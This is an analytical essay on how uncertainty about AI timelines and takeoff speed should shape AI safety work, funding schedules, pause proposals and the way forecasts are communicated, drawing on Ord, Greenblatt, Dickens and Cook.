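In the example of the two projects, the one aimed at short timelines still did some good if timelines were long. Leverage can also be negative, meaning that a project does harm in some scenarios. If the short-timelines project did 4 units of harm in the long case instead of 4 units of good, it would be the better choice only if short timelines were more than 61% likely.

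One reader objected to Greenblatt's reply on the grounds that AI companies, including Anthropic, can argue that powerful AI may be coming soon anyway, so safety-minded people should be at the frontier. The reader said that acting on this argument would shorten timelines that would otherwise have been long. Another reader answered that companies would build AI whatever their justification. Even if that is true, people still decide whether to work for these companies or invest in them, and a mistaken belief in short timelines could lead them to speed AI up.

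*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a more deliberate case for speed and attributes the assumption in its title to OpenAI's strategy. Anyone acting on this case would give up years of preparation before takeoff in the hope of gaining time during it. That could be worthwhile if early AI makes takeoff slower. But MacAskill and Taylor expect it to make takeoff faster, and most of the arguments for linking early arrival with fast takeoff support that view, so this is a risky basis for hurrying.

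Focusing on early scenarios can also damage credibility. Cotton-Barratt worried that if this work grew too large and seemed to imply that AI was definitely coming soon, it would look silly when AI didn't arrive, making it harder to win attention for later scenarios. He thought people could guard against this, presumably by stating the actual probability that AI would arrive early.

### Work for fast and slow takeoffs

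Takeoff speed affects how much safety work other people will do. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a takeoff lasting years or decades would let researchers study the systems that posed the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also grow to match concern about climate change, leading to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. In a takeoff of days, weeks or months, people would have to rely mostly on work already finished. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore advised researchers to aim direct safety research at fast takeoffs.

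They gave different advice on strategy, because strategic decisions can change how likely a fast takeoff is. Multiplying probability by leverage leaves this out. If pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and Vᵢ is its value, a small change in both adds about

Σ pᵢ × ΔVᵢ + Σ Δpᵢ × Vᵢ

Suppose a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, and humanity's chance of survival is 40% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one. A research project that raises survival in the fast case by 2 percentage points adds 0.6 points to the overall chance of survival. A policy that lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 27% adds 1.2 points. Someone who planned as if the takeoff were certain to be fast would give the policy no value.

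Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain, which they expected to be hard to understand and control. That is a reason to avoid it if takeoff will be fast. But AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, so developing it could make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested this might be enough to prefer it. They also feared that warnings about self-improving AI could encourage people to build self-improving AI.

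Some safety work is useful only if there is enough time during takeoff. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans that need different amounts of political will. With strong international cooperation, people could have about ten years for safety work and keep takeoff slow. With only the US government's support, they might have one to three years. A leading company acting alone could use its lead of two to nine months. In the least favourable plan, a small team has limited computing power and little support from its own company. Preparing a treaty therefore has most of its leverage when international cooperation is strong, while safeguards that a few people can install quickly with few resources matter most when a small team has little support.

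Slow takeoffs don't favour all policy work. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that AI would change the economy and society long before it became superhuman, so institutional reforms designed today might be irrelevant by then. Technical work faces a similar problem, because companies will try to fix any fault in weaker systems that annoys customers. Safety researchers would then contribute most by working on faults that customers can't see, including any that companies have hidden while fixing the visible ones.

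The leverage a scenario gets from its takeoff speed also overlaps with the leverage it gets from its arrival date. Early arrivals tend to come with fast takeoffs, and they deserve focus partly because little other safety work will exist by then. Someone who triples a scenario's weight because AI arrives early, then triples it again because takeoff is fast, may be counting the same lack of safety work twice.

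### Are the most dangerous scenarios the easiest to change?

Greenblatt said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic scenarios. He thought it was reasonable to work on desperate scenarios because they contain much of the risk. But a scenario that contains a lot of risk can still be hard to improve.

A logistic model makes the difference clear. Suppose a piece of work raises the log-odds of survival by a small amount δ in any scenario. If the chance of survival is s, the work raises it by about

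s × (1 − s) × δ

This is largest when s is 50% and falls towards zero as s approaches 0% or 100%. The next table uses a δ of 0.1 and invented risks for two people.

| | Risk in fast takeoff | Risk in slow takeoff | Gain in survival, fast | Gain in survival, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 5% | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Pessimist | 98% | 80% | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |

The moderate should work on the fast takeoff even if its probability is only one in three, because it would then contribute 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 from the slow takeoff. The pessimist should work on the slow takeoff unless the fast one is more than about eight times as likely.

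Delaney calls these attitudes "firefighting" and "playing to your outs", a card player's term for planning around the few cards that could still win the game. He applies them to timelines too. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely may see most of the danger in AI arriving unusually early, with the typical doomed scenario around the 20th percentile of her timeline. Someone who thinks doom is very likely may expect most of the scenarios where humanity survives to have long timelines, and prefer to improve those. Two people with the same timeline forecast can therefore have good reasons to prepare for different decades.

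The model's weakest assumption is that the same work raises the log-odds equally in every scenario. A safeguard that needs a year of testing will do much less in a three-month takeoff, whatever the risk. The moderate would no longer favor fast-takeoff scenarios if the work were less than about half as effective in them as in slower ones, so she should choose projects that can be ready before takeoff begins.

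## Dividing effort across scenarios

Multiplying a scenario's probability by its leverage shows where one more person would do the most good. To divide a whole field's effort across scenarios, planners also need to know how quickly returns fall as more people work on the same one.

### Why diminishing returns favour spreading

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to spread effort across scenarios. Suppose AI could arrive early, in the middle of the forecast range or late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and safety work has a leverage of 3, 1.5 and 1 in those scenarios. Multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If returns are constant, so that the thousandth researcher on a scenario does as much good as the first, everyone should work on early arrival, even though it has only a 30% chance of happening.

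Returns probably diminish, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. In the logarithmic model that Owen Cotton-Barratt used, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. Let wᵢ be probability times leverage for scenario i, with leverage now measuring the good that each doubling does, and let xᵢ be the scenario's share of all effort. Leaving out constants, the field's expected good is

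Σ wᵢ × ln(xᵢ)

A little more effort on scenario i adds good at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ. If that rate were higher in one scenario than in another, moving people there would help, so the best division makes it equal everywhere:

xᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The shares are therefore proportional to the products, and they change with the forecast.

| Forecast | Probabilities: early, middle, late | Products | Shares of effort |
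|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 50%, 33%, 17% |
| Wider | 40%, 20%, 40% | 1.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 63%, 16%, 21% |
| Earlier | 50%, 35%, 15% | 1.5, 0.525, 0.15 | 69%, 24%, 7% |

Widening the forecast moves effort from the middle to both ends, but the early scenario gains three times as much as the late one because its leverage is three times as high. With constant returns, the early scenario would get all the effort in all three rows. Small errors in the shares don't matter much. If the original forecast is right and the field divides its effort according to either of the other rows, it loses about as much as it would from a 9% budget cut.

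How widely to spread effort across scenarios depends on how fast returns diminish. Under the original forecast, if doubling the effort on a scenario does 41% more good, the best split is 64% for early arrival and 29% and 7% for the other two scenarios. If doubling does 87% more good, early arrival gets 98%.

The formula also assumes that each project helps in only one scenario. Ryan Greenblatt argues that work aimed at short timelines transfers well to long ones, and such transfer would greatly change how effort should be divided. In the original example, if work aimed at early arrival is at least a quarter as useful in the late scenario as work designed for it, no effort should go specifically to the late scenario. Toby Ord's best counterexamples are therefore projects that quick work cannot replace, such as founding a research field or preparing a treaty.

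The late scenario may need dividing too, because it can include cases that call for different preparations. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026 for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, worried that forecasters' late dates mix cases where AI is technically hard with cases where a war stops progress.

### Specialists in a diversified field

One researcher's work barely changes the total effort on any scenario, so the returns to her work are close to constant and she should usually pick one scenario. Specialising also helps because people are good at different things. Suppose one researcher could do 10 units of work on early arrival or 4 on late arrival, and another could do 3 or 9. If each specialises, the field gets 10 units for early arrival and 9 for late, compared with 6.5 for each if both split their time equally.

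The best choice for a newcomer also depends on what everyone else is doing. If the field in the original example had put 70% of its effort into early arrival, 22% into the middle and 8% into late arrival, the rates wᵢ/xᵢ would be 1.3, 2.7 and 3.8. A newcomer with no special skills would do almost three times as much good on late arrival as on early arrival, even though late arrival has the smallest product. The leverage figures used here should leave out neglect. Many people rate the leverage of early arrival highly partly because little work will have been done by then, and dividing by existing effort would count that twice.

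Ord told 80,000 Hours that he was frustrated by people saying everyone should only do work that could pay off within a year. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go that far, and Ord acknowledged that people might say it just to nudge a field that had too many slow projects. Ord agreed with nearly all of Greenblatt's points and thought Greenblatt was right to work on short timelines. But he didn't think those points applied to someone with, for example, an even chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035.

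Another of Ord's examples is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for fundamentally different ways to align AI that could give stronger guarantees. Ord thinks any governments that become willing to delay superintelligence will be more likely to do so if such an alternative exists. Without one, they might think they must either take the risk or give up the benefits for good. He also suggested listing the projects that people would wish somebody had started if AI turned out to be 10 or 15 years away.

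### Does the field already bet on early arrival?

In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

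A large share of effort on early arrival doesn't prove him right. In the original example, a scenario with a 30% probability deserves half of all effort, but its leverage would have to be 27 instead of 3 to justify 90%.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, replied to Ord that the field does not hedge well against early arrival. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems that would remain even if people solved alignment, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and permanent mass unemployment. Most agendas for these problems assume that the answer is research. In his reply to Ord, Dickens argued that relying on research assumes long timelines, and said he had seen almost no report address how anyone would solve these problems if timelines were short. He also thought people put too much work into alignment relative to delaying AI.

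Ord and Dickens could both be right, because a field can aim too much of its alignment work at scenarios where AI arrives early and too little of its work on other problems at those same scenarios. To find out, someone would have to sort projects by the problem they address and when they should produce results, then compare the share of work aimed at each period within each problem.

### Expected value, robustness and triggers

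So far the aim has been to maximise expected value. Robust decision making instead looks for a plan that does acceptably well in every scenario. A third approach is to decide in advance which evidence will change the plan. The next table compares the three approaches using invented payoffs and the original probabilities.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick safeguards | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |
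| New research field | 0 | 6 | 14 | 6.6 |
| Compromise project | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| New field, with a trigger for switching to safeguards | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7.7 |

Of the first three plans, the new field has the highest expected value. With the earlier forecast, its value falls to 4.2, and quick safeguards have the highest value, at 6.7. If the planner requires at least 4 units in every scenario, only the compromise project qualifies, whatever the probabilities are. This requirement is useful for a committee whose members can't agree on a forecast, but new evidence about the probabilities could not change the choice. The result also depends on which scenarios the committee lists, since hardly any project would do well if AI arrived next month.

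A field can be robust even if none of its projects is. If it put half its effort into quick safeguards and half into the new field, it would produce about 5, 5 and 8 units in the three scenarios. That is at least as good as the compromise in every scenario, and diminishing returns would make the split look even better. So robustness is a better test for a whole portfolio than for one person's career.

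The trigger plan starts the new field but keeps a small team ready to switch to safeguards. In the early scenario, it yields 7 units if the warning comes in time. If it yields only 1 unit otherwise, it beats the new field alone when the chance of a timely warning is above 39%.

A usable trigger specifies a measurement, a threshold, a response and who has the authority to act. People may still disagree about whether the threshold has been met, as Ajeya Cotra and Anthropic do about the one in Anthropic's safety policy. A planner can therefore set a lower threshold for responses that take few resources, where a false alarm does little harm, and a higher one for responses that take many.

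Warnings may also be least reliable when they matter most. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that early arrivals of advanced AI tend to come with fast takeoffs, which give institutions less warning. Some preparations for early arrival therefore have to be in place before any trigger is met.

### Does a pause suit every timeline?

One campaigner for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development argues that people should choose measures that work on any timeline and spend less time on forecasts. On this view, a plan that changes with each new forecast is too fragile. A pause seems to avoid this problem because the demand stays the same whether dangerous AI is one year away or fifteen.

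But the chance of getting a pause in time depends on the timeline. Under the wide lognormal forecasts used earlier for projects, a pause that takes three years to negotiate has a 90% chance of coming before AI if the median is 12 years away, but only 35% if the median is two years away. The value of delaying AI also varies by scenario. Dickens thinks a pause is the best answer if timelines are short, but he is less sure about long timelines, because some research might then do more good.

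The best time to pause is also disputed. In a working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that under many assumptions it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who also counts future generations could justify a much longer delay. Bostrom adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

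Ord prefers a moratorium that would stay in force until society had a compelling reason to lift it. He acknowledges that companies might stockpile computing power during the moratorium, or operate just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. But the moratorium might become easier to maintain as people got used to it. The risk of stockpiling probably grows with the length of the moratorium, so the best design depends on how long people expect to need it.

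Preparing for a pause suits a wider range of timelines than the pause itself. Legal powers, ways to verify compliance and contacts between governments would be useful whenever AI arrives, if there is time to set them up. Governments could then tie the start of a pause to a trigger.

### How fast to spend the money

Funders also have to divide their money between years. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model for a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. A stripped-down version has three equations:

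- change in money: M′ = rM − x
- change in research: R′ = x^η
- chance of success if AI arrives now: 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R − R₀)))

Money M grows at the rate r and shrinks with spending x. The stock of research R grows with spending, but with diminishing returns. In the full model, Cook guessed that doubling the research budget produces only 23% more research. R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and k sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest average chance of success over all arrival dates. The full model also includes spending on influence over AI developers, and this influence fades with a half-life of about three years.

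For 2022 to 2030, the model recommended spending roughly these shares of capital each year:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

By their estimate, funders were spending at most 3% a year. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is close but slower if it is further away. The S-shaped success curve probably explains this. Well below R₀, extra research hardly helps until there is a lot of it, so a funder with time should save until it can afford enough. The same curve weakens the case for dividing effort, because a small budget split across several scenarios may be too little in all of them.

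Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm" that reveals exactly when AGI will arrive. The model's measure of success rose by 36% with six months' warning and 10% of the remaining money spent after the alarm, and by 56% with a year's warning and 20% spent. Real warnings are far less clear, so these figures overstate what a trigger would add.

The recommendations are now mainly of historical interest. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It leaves out research that other people pay for and any effect of spending on when AI arrives. The estimate of available money started from about $32 billion in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. The model assumed that savings would grow steadily, so it left out the risk of losing the money, which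 is a reason to spend early.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if AI was coming soon. The paper acknowledges that the model is wrong, though it might still be right in the ways that matter. The two models' rates differ by a factor of five or more, which is too much to base a budget on, but in both models the best rate is higher when timelines are shorter.

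Better forecasts could help such a funder a lot. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) considered a funder that was nearly certain of medium timelines, then became convinced that they were short and changed its spending to match. This raised the model's measure of success by 40%, compared with 20% for a funder that changed from short to medium timelines. An ordinary update would gain less than these large changes of mind, but the results are evidence against the campaigner's view that forecasts rarely matter for action.

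### Two mistakes governments could make

Ord expects that ministers who hear that experts disagree will choose whichever date suits them, as long as some expert finds it credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. If an evacuation plan would save 1,000 lives in an eruption, it would save 200 on average in the first year alone, but a mayor who assumes there will be no eruption counts that benefit as zero.

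The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. In the version of the example that Ord gave 80,000 Hours, some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan that it can use at the first signs of an eruption. But it should also start now on the earthworks for a later eruption, because they take years to build.

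US controls on exporting advanced chips to China show how a policy's value can depend on when AI arrives. In the Forethought essay, Ord writes that the White House knew the controls might push China to build up its own chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines. If AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build one. Ord also told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. A government with a wide forecast should compare how such policies perform under several arrival dates before it commits to a policy.

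Wiblin said that some officials already have short or broad timelines, but their governments hardly act on them. A budget line or a named official with a deadline would therefore be better evidence that a government is hedging than a minister's stated forecast.

### Stating a wide forecast

An official needs to know which milestone a forecast is about, when the forecast was made, and the chance of reaching the milestone in each period that matters to her decisions. Ord's forecast from early 2026 could be stated as a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, an even chance by 2038, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century or never happens. He thinks even "no idea when it will happen" summarizes a forecast like Kokotajlo's better than its median of four years, which most people would take to mean three to five years.

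Friends and voters may want something shorter. One reader told Ord that people found "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. The dates may need updating after the November 2026 evidence, but the format is good because it includes both an early date, which is a reason for urgency, and a later one, which is a reason for patience. Another reader proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American colleges do for admission test scores, but the first reader thought three numbers would confuse most people even more.

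Naming a single year is simpler but can damage a forecaster's credibility. Anyone who had reported only Kokotajlo's most likely year would probably have looked wrong, by his own early-2026 figures.

Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or a crank, and that a crank's predicted events fail to happen 90% of the time. The forecaster names a year for an event, and the year passes without it. If the listener thought she was 90% certain, the probability the listener gives to her being reliable should fall from 50% to 10%. If she had clearly said 50%, it should fall only to 36%.

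Ord expects some of this loss of credibility in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. One reader thought the scenario should therefore have used a later year, while another replied that it can be prudent to warn people about an early danger even if it is less than 50% likely. Stating the probability alongside the year gives people the warning and protects credibility. Ord advises against saying things now that would discredit the field if AI takes until 2035 or longer, because people would still need to listen then.
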